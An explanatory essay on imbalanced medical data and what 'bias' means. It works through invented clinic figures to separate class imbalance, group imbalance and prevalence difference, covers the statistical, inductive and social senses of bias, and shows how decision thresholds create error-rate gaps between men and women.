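# Medical data skewed by real differences between patient groups, and whether the skew is bias

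## Three kinds of imbalance in medical data

Many diseases are more common in one group of patients than in another, partly for biological reasons. Coronary artery disease, in which fatty deposits build up in the arteries that feed the heart, affects more men than women. Melanoma, a cancer of the skin's pigment cells, is far more common in people with light skin than in people with dark skin. Accurate medical records will therefore include more men than women with coronary artery disease, and many more melanomas on light skin than on dark. Researchers who train computer models on such records often call this inequality "imbalance" or "bias" and try to remove it. Whether they should depends on what kind of inequality it is and how it arose, but researchers often use one name for several different things.

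### How a model learns from records

A diagnostic model is a formula that estimates the probability of disease from facts about a patient, such as age, blood pressure or the pixels of a photograph. Developers collect records of past patients, each containing these facts and a label, "disease" or "no disease", and use a computer to find a formula that fits them. In *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine*, Basile, Villaschi and colleagues (2026) describe this approach, called supervised learning, as the most common one in cardiology and the basis of most diagnostic AI tools that regulators have approved.

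The ordinary way to do the fitting is empirical risk minimisation. For each record, a loss function turns the gap between the model's estimate and the true label into a penalty. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. A sick patient whom the model put at 80% then costs 0.22, and a sick patient whom it put at 10% costs 2.30. Training adjusts the numbers inside the formula, its parameters, to make the average penalty as low as possible. Kumar and Rose (2026), in *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness*, a study of deaths among heart-failure patients, write the quantity to minimise as

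(1/n) × [ℓ(θ, z₁) + ℓ(θ, z₂) + … + ℓ(θ, zₙ)]

where θ stands for the parameters, z₁ to zₙ for the n training records, and ℓ for the loss on one record.

Every record has the same weight in this average, so a group's influence grows with its share of the records. If 80% of the records come from men, the average is 0.8 times the men's average loss plus 0.2 times the women's. A change to the formula that lowers the men's loss by 0.01 and raises the women's by 0.03 lowers the overall average by 0.002, so it will be kept in training. The procedure includes no check on whether 80% is the right share. For this reason, Kumar and Rose also compute the loss separately for each group when they evaluate a model.

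Developers test the finished model on records they kept out of training, because a model can fit its training records closely and still fail on new patients. Basile and colleagues describe a typical split as 70% of records for training, 20% for tuning and 10% for the final test.

### Measuring performance

Suppose a model has assessed twenty patients (invented here), and their doctors later find out who had the disease.

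| Estimated risk | Patients | With disease | Without disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 40% | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 10% | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| All | 20 | 7 | 13 |

To act on the estimates, a clinic needs a decision threshold, the lowest risk at which it will intervene, for instance by ordering another test. With a threshold of 30%, the model flags the ten patients in the top two rows. Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients the model flags, here 6 of 7, or 86%; the other 14% is the false negative rate. Specificity is the share of healthy patients the model does not flag, here 9 of 13, or 69%; the other 31% is the false positive rate. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the disease, here 6 of 10, or 60%. If the clinic raises the threshold to 50%, sensitivity drops to 57%, while specificity rises to 92% and positive predictive value to 80%.

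The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, examine ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Clinicians often use it with a threshold of 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each malignant tumour operated on. In a test on 894 women, ADNEX flagged 578 at this threshold, of whom 414 had cancer, and missed 20 cancers. Sensitivity was 95%, specificity 64% and positive predictive value 72%.

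AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that the model scores a random diseased patient above a random healthy one, with ties counting as half. The table has 7 × 13 = 91 pairs of one diseased and one healthy patient. The diseased patient has the higher score in 66 of them and the same score in 19, so the AUROC is (66 + 9.5)/91, or 0.83. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

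A model is calibrated if, among patients given a risk of r, a share r have the disease. The invented model is perfectly calibrated, since 4 of 5 patients at 80% were ill, 2 of 5 at 40% and 1 of 10 at 10%. Calibration within groups applies the same test to each group separately, and a model can pass the overall test but fail this one. If the two ill patients in the middle row were both men and the three healthy ones all women, 40% would be too low for the men and too high for the women.

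A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100 would not change its AUROC, a measure of ranking, but a doctor who relied on the new numbers would advise even the women at highest risk against advanced surgery. The unaltered model had an AUROC of 0.91 in their test but still underestimated risk, as 23% more women had cancer than it predicted.

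Some measures also depend on how common the disease is among the patients tested. Accuracy, the share of all patients whom the model classifies correctly, is a well-known example. *Addressing Fairness, Bias, and Appropriate Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Fletcher, Nakeshimana and Olubeko, 2021) describes a disease that 1% of patients have, where a model that calls everyone healthy is 99% accurate but has a sensitivity of zero. Positive predictive value also depends on how common the disease is. If the table had ten times as many healthy patients with the same scores, sensitivity, specificity and AUROC would not change, but only 6 in 46 flags at the 30% threshold would be correct.

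Sensitivity and AUROC can still differ between groups for other reasons. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) reports that sensitivity ranged from 0.10 to 0.98 across patient subgroups in a test involving enlarged hearts, and that differences in disease rates alone could not explain the disparities. An automated search found these subgroups, and the gaps between them were larger than those between ordinary demographic groups.

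### Class imbalance, group imbalance and prevalence difference

Three features of a dataset are commonly called imbalance. Class imbalance means that one outcome, usually "diseased", is much rarer in the data than the other. Group imbalance means that one group of patients, such as women, has far fewer records than another. A prevalence difference means that the share of patients with the disease differs between groups. Each can occur without the other two, as these invented datasets of 1,000 patients show.

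| Dataset | Sex | With disease | Without disease | Share with disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class imbalance only | Women | 50 | 450 | 10% |
| | Men | 50 | 450 | 10% |
| Group imbalance only | Women | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| | Men | 400 | 400 | 50% |
| Prevalence difference only | Women | 150 | 350 | 30% |
| | Men | 350 | 150 | 70% |

The total and three other numbers determine every count in a table of two patient groups by disease status. *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* (Ma, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) uses α for the share of records from one group, say men, and π for the prevalence in each group. Diseased women then make up (1 − α) × π(women) of the data, and the overall share of diseased patients is α × π(men) + (1 − α) × π(women). Group imbalance depends only on α, prevalence difference depends only on the two πs, and class imbalance depends on all three.

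We can learn little from a count of sick women alone because, as the product in the first formula shows, it depends on both the number of women and their rate of illness. Sick men outnumber sick women in the second dataset (400 to 100) and in the third (350 to 150). But in the second, women and men are equally likely to be ill, and there are fewer sick women only because the dataset includes fewer women.

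The remedies differ. Recruiting 600 more women with the same disease rate would correct the imbalance in the second dataset, but the disease would be just as rare in the first, and its prevalence among women in the third would still be 30%.

Writers nonetheless conflate the three. Tasci, Zhuge and colleagues (2022), in *Bias and Class Imbalance in Oncologic Data*, discuss the under-representation of some sexes and races in cancer data as a source of class imbalance. Fletcher and colleagues use "unbalanced" both for a dataset with few sick patients and for their own study of lung disease in India, which had 171 men and 132 women. The machine-learning literature does have separate terms. *Change is Hard* (2023) distinguishes "class imbalance" from "attribute imbalance", which corresponds to group imbalance. The confusion probably arises partly because real datasets tend to have all three kinds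 of imbalance at once. *One Size Fits None* (2025) covers three hospital datasets in which the event to predict, such as death or the failure of a transplanted organ, is rare. Its frequency varies between subgroups, and the subgroups differ greatly in size. In the mortality dataset, 71% of patients are White and 2% are Asian.

### What counts as physiological

A difference in prevalence is physiological to the extent that its causes lie in the body. For the diseases covered here, these causes are mainly hormones, anatomy, pigmentation and the way risk rises with age.

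Hormones and age both affect the gap between men and women in heart disease. According to *Hormonal Modulation in Chronic Coronary Syndrome*, women before menopause have much less obstructive coronary disease than men of the same age, but this advantage fades after menopause and eventually disappears. *Coronary artery surgery outcome differences by sex* reports that women typically develop the disease about a decade later than men. The size of the gap in a dataset should therefore depend on the patients' ages. Anatomy also contributes. *Exploring associations between estrogen and gene candidates* mentions that women have smaller coronary arteries on average and that fatty deposits break down differently in women and men.

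Melanin is the main biological reason skin cancer rates differ between groups. Its darker form, eumelanin, absorbs and scatters ultraviolet light before the light can damage DNA, and *Multi-trait analysis of pigmentation traits in relation to skin and ocular cancers* links lighter pigmentation to higher rates of skin cancer. People of all skin tones have roughly the same number of pigment-producing cells, but the type, amount and distribution of melanin vary. *A Comprehensive Review of the Role of UV Radiation in Photoaging Processes* includes one estimate that dark skin has a natural sun protection factor of 13.4, about four times the 3.3 of light skin.

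Physiology can also create a presentation difference, in which the same disease produces different signs, images or test values in different groups. Nastouli, Apostolos and colleagues (2026), in *Coronary Artery Disease in Women*, report that women with chest pain more often have problems in the heart's smallest vessels, which a standard X-ray of the main arteries can miss. A dataset whose labels depend on that X-ray may record some ill women as healthy.

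Bodily and social causes are rarely easy to separate. Nastouli and colleagues put the lifetime risk of coronary disease at 49% for men and 32% for women, but they warn against treating oestrogen as the sole explanation. Smoking, diabetes, stress and access to care also affect the risk, and several of these vary with social roles, so the 17-point gap should not be attributed to physiology alone.

### Sex, skin tone and race as variables

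Sex, skin tone and race often sit side by side in a dataset as columns of the same kind, yet they describe different things.

Sex is a set of bodily traits: chromosomes, gonads, hormones and anatomy. The sex column in a medical record captures them only crudely. Deb, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Sex and gender classification in clinical decision-support tools*, distinguish these biological characteristics from the sex recorded at birth and from legal sex. They examined 84 online medical calculators that ask for sex or gender and found 16 in which the question did not match the possible answers, usually because the tool asked for gender and offered "male" and "female". Recorded sex is still a good guide to the body for most patients. It is less reliable for transgender patients, and it does not show whether a woman has passed menopause, which matters a good deal for heart disease.

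Skin tone is a measured trait that varies continuously. An instrument can express it as an angle calculated from the skin's lightness and yellowness, with lower values for darker skin. *Skin Tone in Hyperspectral Imaging and Its Implications for Fairness in AI* (van de Weerd, van de Berg and colleagues, 2026) reports values from −0.7 to 75.8 in 45 women. Most image collections have no such readings. Those that label skin tone usually use the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists designed to classify how skin reacts to sunlight. *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling* describes it as the most widely used scale in both dermatology and machine learning, even though it does not measure tone. The newer Monk scale, which has ten shades, does. The number of "dark" images in a dataset therefore depends partly on the scale and the cutoff.

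Race is a social category that only loosely predicts physical traits such as skin tone. *Skin Colour Does Not Define Ethnicity* (Lu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared 14,532 colour measurements from people in eight self-described ethnic groups. For the median pair of groups, 89.4% of the samples in one had a counterpart in the other that the eye could barely tell apart, if at all. That figure may overstate the overlap, because the comparison apparently pooled ten parts of the body, so a palm in one group could match a cheek in another. Average tone did differ between groups. The African group had a mean lightness of 39.6, while the means for the other seven ranged from 52.7 to 63.5. Researchers sometimes substitute race for skin tone when tone wasn't recorded. *A Systematic Review of the Effectiveness of Assessing Skin Changes* does this, and warns that it will put some patients in the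 wrong group.

The looseness matters most when a model treats race as biology. Kumar and Rose describe an equation, still in use in American hospitals, that estimates a heart-failure patient's risk of dying. It gives a Black patient a lower risk than a non-Black patient with identical test results and history. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* identifies the error as using a social category as a stable biological variable without justification. It recommends that researchers state what the category stands for in each model, whether a bodily trait, an exposure or the effects of racism. Disease rates can differ between racial groups, and a dataset can record the difference accurately, but that accuracy is not evidence that the cause is physiological.

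Suppose a hospital has a heart-disease dataset with correct diagnoses, and its proportions of men and women, sick and healthy, match those in the target population, the patients on whom the hospital will use the model. Suppose also that the difference in disease rates between the sexes comes from hormones, anatomy and age. Training on these records will still minimise an average error that sick women barely affect, because there are few of them. This raises the question of whether data that match the patients still need correcting.

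## What the word bias means, and what each meaning implies

Researchers often assume that skewed medical data need correcting if they are biased and not otherwise. But "bias" has several established meanings, and the same dataset can be biased in one sense and unbiased in another.

An invented heart clinic illustrates how the meanings differ. It treats patients aged 50 and 70, four-fifths of them men. A research team draws 1,000 of these patients at random and records their diagnoses correctly. To keep the arithmetic simple, the sample has exactly the same mix of patients as the clinic.

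| Patients | Records | With disease | Share with disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men aged 50 | 400 | 80 | 20% |
| Men aged 70 | 400 | 120 | 30% |
| Women aged 50 | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| Women aged 70 | 100 | 25 | 25% |
| All men | 800 | 200 | 25% |
| All women | 200 | 30 | 15% |

The simplest case to start with is one in which the difference between the sexes is entirely physiological, as assumed earlier, and everyone who needs the clinic can reach it. Real clinics rarely meet either condition.

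### Estimator bias

In statistics, an estimator is a rule for calculating an unknown quantity from a sample, such as "divide the number of sick women by the number of women". If θ is the true value and θ̂ the estimate, the bias of the estimator is

E[θ̂] − θ

where E[θ̂] is the average estimate over all the samples that the same method could have produced. Among the clinic's women, the true rate is 15%. Random samples of 200 women would usually miss it by two or three percentage points, so one might give 12% and another 17%. Their average would still be 15%, and the bias is therefore zero. Statisticians call the scatter around the average variance, and a single unlucky sample is an example of variance, not of bias.

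Strictly speaking, only an estimator can be biased in this sense, not a dataset. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2020) make this point in a footnote to *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, a catalogue of fairness definitions. The same records can yield good or bad estimates depending on how people use them. The disease rate in the whole sample, 23%, is an unbiased estimate for the clinic as a whole, but it is eight points too high as an estimate for the women alone.

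By this definition, the excess of sick men in the clinic's data is not a bias, and removing it would create one. If the team deleted the records of 170 of the 200 sick men to match the 30 sick women, the men's disease rate would appear to be 30 in 630, or about 5%, when the true rate is 25%.

Accepting a little estimator bias can reduce variance, so such bias is not always harmful. *AI biases as asymmetries* (Waters and Honenberger, 2025) discusses this trade-off in a review of what bias means in AI. Suppose the clinic had records of only 20 women aged 70. Their observed rate would typically differ from the true 25% by about ten percentage points. The team could average it with the rate for men of the same age, which is based on far more records. The result would be 2.5 points too high on average, but it would vary only about half as much, and its typical error would fall to between five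 and six points.

### Sampling bias

Mitchell and colleagues define sampling bias as a dataset's failure to represent the population the model will be used on. The clinic's sample has no sampling bias if the clinic uses the model on its own patients. Four-fifths of the records come from men because four-fifths of the patients are men. A sample with equal numbers of men and women would represent those patients less well.

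Whether the records are biased depends on where the model is used. A second clinic might treat 800 women and 200 men, all aged 70, whose risks are the same as those of 70-year-olds at the first clinic. A quarter of these women have the disease, so the first clinic's overall rate for women, 15%, is ten percentage points too low for them. The first clinic's records are as accurate as before, but they are a biased sample of the second clinic's patients.

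How much harm this does depends on which numbers the second clinic borrows. The rate for women aged 70 is 25% in both places, so a model that uses age and sex correctly would still give the right answer. The mismatch in age and sex matters only for estimates that ignore one or both. But two hospitals may also differ in ways that nobody recorded, and then even rates broken down by age and sex may not hold at both.

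In *Bias in Machine Learning*, a survey of the term's uses, Hellström, Dignum and Bensch (2020) give an example from image recognition. If every training photograph of a snowmobile also contains snow, a model may learn to look for snow and fail to recognize a snowmobile in a showroom. They also cite a comparison of six common image collections, in which performance fell by more than half on average when models were tested on a different collection from the one they were trained on.

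Mitchell and colleagues count both sampling bias and systematic measurement error as statistical bias, which they describe as a mismatch between the sample and the world as it is. In medical data, measurement error would include a labelling difference in which doctors miss diagnoses more often in one group. The invented clinic has no measurement error because its diagnoses are assumed to be correct.

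### Inductive bias

A model may have to estimate the risk for a 60-year-old woman even though the clinic has no patients aged 60. The records show a rate of 5% for women aged 50 and 25% for women aged 70. A straight line between the two gives 15%. A formula in which risk jumps at menopause and then stays level gives 25%, and a stranger formula could give 90%. All three fit the records equally well, so the choice between them has to depend on something other than the data.

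Bias can also mean inductive bias. In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued that learning is impossible without it. He defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" other than agreement with the training examples (quoted in Waters and Honenberger). A learner with no such basis could repeat what it had seen but could not predict anything about a new patient.

Developers supply much of this bias when they decide which formulas the computer may consider. According to Hellström and colleagues, a computer with too many formulas to choose from may pick one that fits accidents in the training data. They also describe the risk of allowing too few, which is that even the best formula may fit both the patients in that data and new patients badly.

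This definition of bias applies to learning methods, not data, so the clinic's dataset is neither biased nor unbiased under it. Every model trained on the data will have an inductive bias, and needs one, but that bias should suit the disease.

Turney, in *How to Shift Bias*, calculates how inductive bias affects statistical bias in a small simulation. A learner has to guess a yes-or-no answer. With probability s it follows a built-in guess, and otherwise it copies a training example that is wrong with probability p. The size of the statistical bias is (1 − s)p if the built-in guess is correct and (1 − s)p + s if it is incorrect. If 10% of training examples are wrong, a learner with no built-in guess has a statistical bias of 0.10. A correct guess that the learner follows half the time reduces this to 0.05, while an incorrect one raises it to 0.55. A strong assumption can therefore make a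 model much more or much less accurate, depending on whether the assumption is true.

### How a representative sample can produce a biased model

Suppose the research team assumes that ageing from 50 to 70 raises the risk of heart disease by the same number of points in both sexes. Their formula can give men and women different starting risks, but it uses the same increase for age. This simplification is common, but here it is wrong, because the true increase is 10 points for men and 20 for women, who tend to develop the disease later.

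Men supply 80% of the records, so the single increase with the lowest average squared error is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 20, or 12 points. This is 2 points above the men's true increase and 8 points below the women's.

| Patients | True risk | Predicted risk | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men aged 50 | 20% | 19% | −1 |
| Men aged 70 | 30% | 31% | +1 |
| Women aged 50 | 5% | 9% | +4 |
| Women aged 70 | 25% | 21% | −4 |

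The sample represents the clinic perfectly, yet the model's errors are four times as large for women as for men. A million more records in the same proportions would not change this. If the team used equal numbers of men and women, the increase would be 15 points and every error would be 2.5 points, which is smaller than before for women but larger for men. If the formula instead let age have a different effect in each sex, all four errors would disappear without any change to the data.

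*A Review of Fairness and a Practical Guide* (Barr, Erdelyi and colleagues, 2024) calls this effect of minimising average error "algorithm bias" and links it to samples that under-represent some people. In the example, however, the effect arises from a sample that represents everyone in the right proportions.

Small errors in risk can lead to large differences in care. If the clinic orders a further test for everyone with a predicted risk of at least 22%, the model flags the men aged 70 and no women at all. It finds 120 of the 200 sick men and none of the 30 sick women. The true risks would have led the clinic to test the women aged 70 too, and to find 25 of the 30. (The effect is so stark because the threshold happens to lie between 21% and 25%.)

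Even the true risks would give unequal error rates, with a sensitivity of 60% for men and 83% for women. Hellström and colleagues treat unequal false negative rates, unequal false positive rates and several other inequalities as separate kinds of "model bias", and point out that reducing some of them increases others. A claim that a model is unbiased is therefore incomplete unless it names the measure of bias.

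The international standards bodies ISO and IEC warn developers in their technical report *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021) that a model can have unwanted bias even if the data seem unbiased and the testing is rigorous.

### Social bias

Mitchell and colleagues contrast statistical bias with what they call societal bias. Data can be representative and accurate but still record objectionable social arrangements. In their example, perfectly measured crime data would be free of statistical bias but still biased in a moral sense, because crime rates partly reflect social injustice, including the way a society defines crime.

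The heart clinic's table is not enough to determine whether its data are socially biased, because that depends on why more men are ill. If the causes are hormones and anatomy, the difference is not an injustice, because no one has wronged the men. But the extra illness might instead have come from toxic fumes in a factory that hired mostly men and ignored safety rules. In that case, the table could contain the same numbers and the sample would still be statistically unbiased, but the data would record the result of an injustice.

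*Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness* (Traag and Waltman, 2022) defines bias as an unjustified direct causal effect. Under this definition, a difference between groups is not enough to establish bias. Whether an effect is justified is an ethical question that cannot be answered with data alone.

A difference with an innocent cause can also lead to unjust treatment. *Sex and gender differences and biases in artificial intelligence for biomedicine* (Cirillo, Catuara-Solarz and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "historical bias" for cases in which perfectly measured data still lead a model to unwanted results. It gives the example of wrongly assuming that HIV is inherently linked to gay and bisexual men because it is more common among them. Similarly, a doctor who knows that heart disease is more common in men may dismiss a woman's chest pain, and a model could reproduce that mistake,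 even though correct disease rates don't justify the dismissal.

Medical data differ from some of the best-known examples of bias in AI. Hellström and colleagues distinguish a model of "the world as it is" from a model of "the world as it should be". They mention that women led only 5% of the largest American companies in 2018, and that Google reportedly changed its image search to show more women among the results for "CEO". This can be reasonable for a search engine, because users may want to see who could be a chief executive, not only who is one now. But a patient who may have heart disease needs to know their actual risk, and a model that gave men and women equal risks because equality would be preferable would misinform both.

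The contrast is less clear when the label records a decision instead of a disease. "Received heart surgery" depends partly on what doctors decided, much as "received a loan" depends on what a bank decided. A model that predicts such a label accurately may reproduce unfair decisions.

### Definitions that allow for good bias

Some recent definitions cover all of these meanings and allow bias to be good, bad or harmless. ISO/IEC define it as a "systematic difference in treatment of certain objects, people, or groups in comparison to others", where treatment includes observation, representation and prediction as well as decisions. On this definition, a model that correctly gives men a higher average risk is biased, as is any model that sorts patients into groups. ISO/IEC accept this. They say that classification algorithms cannot work without bias, and they reserve "unwanted bias" for the kind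 that developers should address.

The same document has narrower definitions of bias, and the clinic's data can meet one without meeting another. It defines statistical bias as a consistent numerical offset from the true value, and the clinic's estimates have no such offset. It defines data bias as properties of data that, if unaddressed, lead to a system that works better for some groups than for others. The clinic's data led to such a system when the team used a formula with one age increase, but would not have with a more flexible formula. Whether the dataset has "data bias" therefore depends partly on what developers do with it.

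ISO/IEC also separate bias from fairness. A university that hires mostly people with relevant qualifications is biased towards them but can be fair. If it rejected every applicant, it would be unbiased, but qualified applicants would call it unfair. Barr and colleagues recommend keeping this distinction because researchers often use "bias" and "unfairness" interchangeably. They add that the European Union's AI Act defines neither term, so developers must look for definitions in technical standards.

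Cirillo and colleagues divide sex and gender biases into desirable and undesirable ones, according to their effect on patients. A desirable bias uses real differences to diagnose more precisely or choose better treatment. An undesirable bias discriminates unnecessarily, often because evidence is missing or skewed. They suggest, for instance, that depression may appear more common in women partly because the usual questionnaires ask about symptoms that women have more often. By their test, the clinic's data would support a desirable bias if they helped doctors estimate risk correctly in both sexes, and an undesirable one if they led doctors to overlook sick women.

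Istasy, Lee and colleagues (2022) apply a similar distinction to melanoma in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Health Equity in Oncology*, a review of 133 articles. They credit the distinction to one of those articles, by Lee, Guo and Nambudiri. Melanoma is more common in men than in women overall, so they say a training sample with more men would have a desirable bias, because it would reflect the true rates.

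This use of the word is confusing. If the sample reflects the true rates in the target population, it has no sampling bias, desirable or otherwise. The advice to include "more men" is also ambiguous, because it could refer to everyone in the sample or only to those with melanoma. Suppose, with invented figures, that a population has equal numbers of men and women, and that 3% of the men and 2% of the women have melanoma. A random sample of 10,000 people would include about 5,000 men, 150 of them with melanoma, and 5,000 women, 100 of them with melanoma. In a collection of melanoma images alone, 60% should therefore come from men. But if developers tried to represent the difference in prevalence by making men 60% of the whole sample, they would have 180 melanomas from men and 80 from women, which exaggerates the difference.

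The label "desirable" can also support opposite policies. Cirillo and colleagues report that 67% of patients in trials of cardiovascular devices are male, and recommend a desirable bias *towards women* to learn more about sex differences. Istasy and colleagues recommend more men. Each recommendation may suit its purpose, which is to learn about a neglected group in the first case and to match disease rates in the second. But a developer who knows only that some biases are desirable still has to work out which purpose applies.

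Waters and Honenberger offer the most general definition, following the philosopher Thomas Kelly in defining bias as the violation of a symmetry standard that is relevant in the context. A coin that lands heads 60% of the time is biased because we expect the two sides to come up equally often. They argue that a completely unbiased system would describe the world wrongly, because the world is full of asymmetries. In their view, a bias may be unacceptable because it makes a representation inaccurate, treats people unfairly, or departs from a sound method of reasoning.

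The clinic's dataset is biased on this definition because it is not symmetric between the sexes, but none of the three reasons applies to it. Waters and Honenberger reach the same conclusion about a dataset in which prostate cancer is more common among male patients than female ones, and write, "Acceptable bias. No action needed".

They also conclude that no action is needed for a prostate-cancer model with a higher false positive rate for men. That conclusion does not carry over to heart disease. Almost all patients at risk of prostate cancer are recorded as male, so a model's performance for women matters little. Heart disease kills many women, and a model that misses their cases does serious harm even if their rate of disease is lower. A model trained on the heart data may therefore need action even if the data do not.

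### Whether "unbiased" hides injustice

If accurate data can record injustice, calling them unbiased may be a mistake. The word suggests approval, and a hospital manager who hears it may stop looking for problems. Mitchell and colleagues observe that in popular media "biased" has come to mean that a model's performance differs without justification for disadvantaged groups. Many listeners will therefore take "unbiased" as a claim about justice, even if a statistician meant something narrower.

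In a short exchange about radiology, researchers disagreed about whether concerns about equity belong in work on medical AI. Pot, Kieusseyan and Prainsack (2021), in *Not all biases are bad*, argued that bias in medical AI often has a social dimension as well as a technical one. Iannessi, Beaumont and Bertrand (2021), in *Letter to the editor*, replied that equity is a socio-political notion, and that bringing it into the design of algorithms could harm their main purpose, patient care. Pot and Prainsack (2021), in *Reply to Letter to the Editor*, answered that medical datasets are never straightforward representations of bodies and populations. They compared datasets to "funhouse mirrors" that reflect how a society distributes access to resources, and concluded that people should consider equity when deciding whether a dataset is biased in the first place.

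Pot and Prainsack are right that real datasets often differ from the invented one, but that does not mean one word should cover both accuracy and justice. For example, three clinics could all have records showing heart disease in 25% of men and 15% of women.

At one clinic, the figures are correct and the difference comes from hormones and anatomy. Nothing in the data needs repair.

At another factory, the figures are also correct, but some of the men are ill because of the factory's toxic fumes. The injustice is real, and the remedy is to clean up the factory and treat or compensate the men. If developers altered the records so that men and women appeared equally ill, the model would underestimate the risk for the men the factory had harmed. The accurate figures are also evidence of what the factory did.

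At the last clinic, 20% of women have the disease, but doctors have missed some cases, so the data put the rate at 15%. These data are biased even in the narrow, statistical sense, and the remedy is to correct the diagnoses.

If we call the data from the last two clinics "biased" without saying which kind of bias we mean, we don't know what to fix. Statistical bias is about whether the data match the target population, while social bias is about whether a group suffers an unjust disadvantage. Answering one question doesn't answer the other, so a person can call the factory workers' records accurate and still condemn the factory.

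The objection is stronger for the choice of target population. Suppose only a fifth of a heart clinic's patients are women because doctors refer fewer women than men with equally serious symptoms. A random sample of those patients has no sampling bias if the target population is the clinic's patients, but it does if the target is everyone who needs a heart clinic. A developer who compares the data only with the clinic's own patients will not notice that women are underrepresented. Mitchell and colleagues warn that a model can satisfy fairness criteria among the people it is applied to while its developers overlook unfairness in how those people came to be in that group.

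The choice of label raises the same difficulty. Cirillo and colleagues mention a commercial algorithm that used the cost of patients' care as a stand-in for their health. Because access to care was unequal, the algorithm discriminated by race. The problem came from the decision to treat cost as a measure of need, and it could arise even if the cost records were accurate. Concern for equity would have helped patients when that decision was made. The warning from Iannessi and colleagues is persuasive if it means that developers should not change correct diagnoses to make groups look equal. It is much less persuasive as a reason to leave equity out of decisions about whom a model should serve and what it should predict.

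Waters and Honenberger recommend that anyone who calls a system biased specify which standard it violates and whether the violation is undesirable. The same rule would be useful for "unbiased". For example, a research team could report that its diagnoses are correct, that its sample represents the patients of one clinic, and that it does not know why so few of those patients are women.

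## How different disease rates change a model's predictions

A difference in disease rates affects a model's predictions even when the diagnoses are correct and the sample is representative. If a disease is more common in men than in women, an accurate model gives a man and a woman with identical test results different risks, and its error rates usually differ between the sexes. More data would not remove either effect.

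### From a finding to a risk

Bayes' rule gives the chance of disease after a test result. It is simplest in odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. A risk of 50% is odds of 1, and a risk of 25% is odds of 1/3. Write D for disease, H for health, F for a finding such as an abnormal heart tracing, and g for the patient's group. Then

P(D | F, g) = P(F | D, g) × P(D | g) / P(F | g)

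The same formula with H in place of D gives the chance that the patient is healthy. Dividing one by the other removes P(F | g):

P(D | F, g) / P(H | F, g) = [P(F | D, g) / P(F | H, g)] × [P(D | g) / P(H | g)]

The left side is the posterior odds, the odds of disease once the doctor knows the finding. On the right, the prior odds, which come from the group's prevalence, are multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the finding occurs in diseased patients than in healthy ones. If there is no presentation difference, the likelihood ratio is the same in both groups, so their posterior odds differ by the same factor as their prior odds.

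Suppose a finding occurs in 80% of patients with a disease and 20% of patients without it, for both sexes, so its likelihood ratio is 4. Half of the men and a quarter of the women have the disease, so the prior odds are 1 for men and 1/3 for women. A man with the finding has posterior odds of 4 × 1 = 4, or a risk of 80%. A woman with the same finding has posterior odds of 4 × 1/3 = 4/3, or a risk of 57%.

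| Patients | With disease | Without disease | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men with the finding | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| Men without it | 100 | 400 | 20% |
| Women with the finding | 200 | 150 | 57% |
| Women without it | 50 | 600 | 8% |

These risks are correct only for the groups in the table. Paulus and Kent (2020), in *Predictably unequal*, point out that nobody can measure an individual's risk directly, the way a nurse measures blood pressure. A model estimates it from people who seem similar, so the estimate depends on how similarity is defined. The 57% figure is right for women with this finding, but a woman's estimate would change if the model also included her age or cholesterol.

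### What a threshold does to correct risks

A clinic that treats patients with a risk of 60% or more will treat only the men with the finding. It will treat 400 of the 500 sick men and none of the 250 sick women, even though every probability in the table is correct. The result depends heavily on the threshold.

| Threshold | Sensitivity, men | Sensitivity, women | False positive rate, men | False positive rate, women |
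|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| 30% | 80% | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| 15% | 100% | 80% | 100% | 20% |

The jumps are this large because the example has only one yes-or-no finding. With a score that has many possible values, the changes are smoother, but the gap between the groups can persist across the whole range of thresholds. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) shows such a gap in its plot of a calibrated score's error rates for groups with prevalences of 50% and 30%.

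In this example, the finding separates sick from healthy equally well in both sexes, so they share one ROC curve, the graph of sensitivity against the false positive rate at every threshold. Prevalence determines only where a given risk threshold falls on that curve. Fletcher and colleagues explain such gaps by saying that biology and prevalence give each group its own ROC curve, which is only partly right, because a difference in prevalence alone doesn't produce separate curves. Separate curves require another difference between the groups, such as in how the disease presents.

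Whether the clinic is wronging the women depends on why it chose 60%. That threshold makes sense if treating a healthy patient does one and a half times as much harm as treating a sick patient does good, because the expected harm and benefit are then equal at a 60% risk. If each sick patient treated counts as +1 and each healthy patient treated as −1.5, treating the men with the finding scores 400 − 150, or +250. Treating the women with the finding scores 200 − 225, or −25, so a clinic that lowered its threshold to treat them would harm women on balance. This assumes that the benefits and harms are the same for both sexes. If the disease were deadlier in women, or the treatment safer for them, their threshold should be lower.

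### A model that cannot tell the sexes apart

Now suppose the model uses only the finding and trains on equal numbers of men and women. Of the 850 patients with the finding, 600 are ill, so the model gives all 850 a risk of 71%. That is 9 points too low for the men and about 13 points too high for the women. Patients without the finding get 13%, which is also wrong for both sexes. Both figures depend on the ratio of men to women in the training data. With four men for every woman, the 71% would become 77%, but the separate risks for men and women would not change.

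Yet this model has the same error rates in both sexes. At the 60% threshold it flags everyone with the finding, which gives a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%. If fairness is judged by error rates, this model looks fairer than the one with correct probabilities, even though its own probabilities are wrong.

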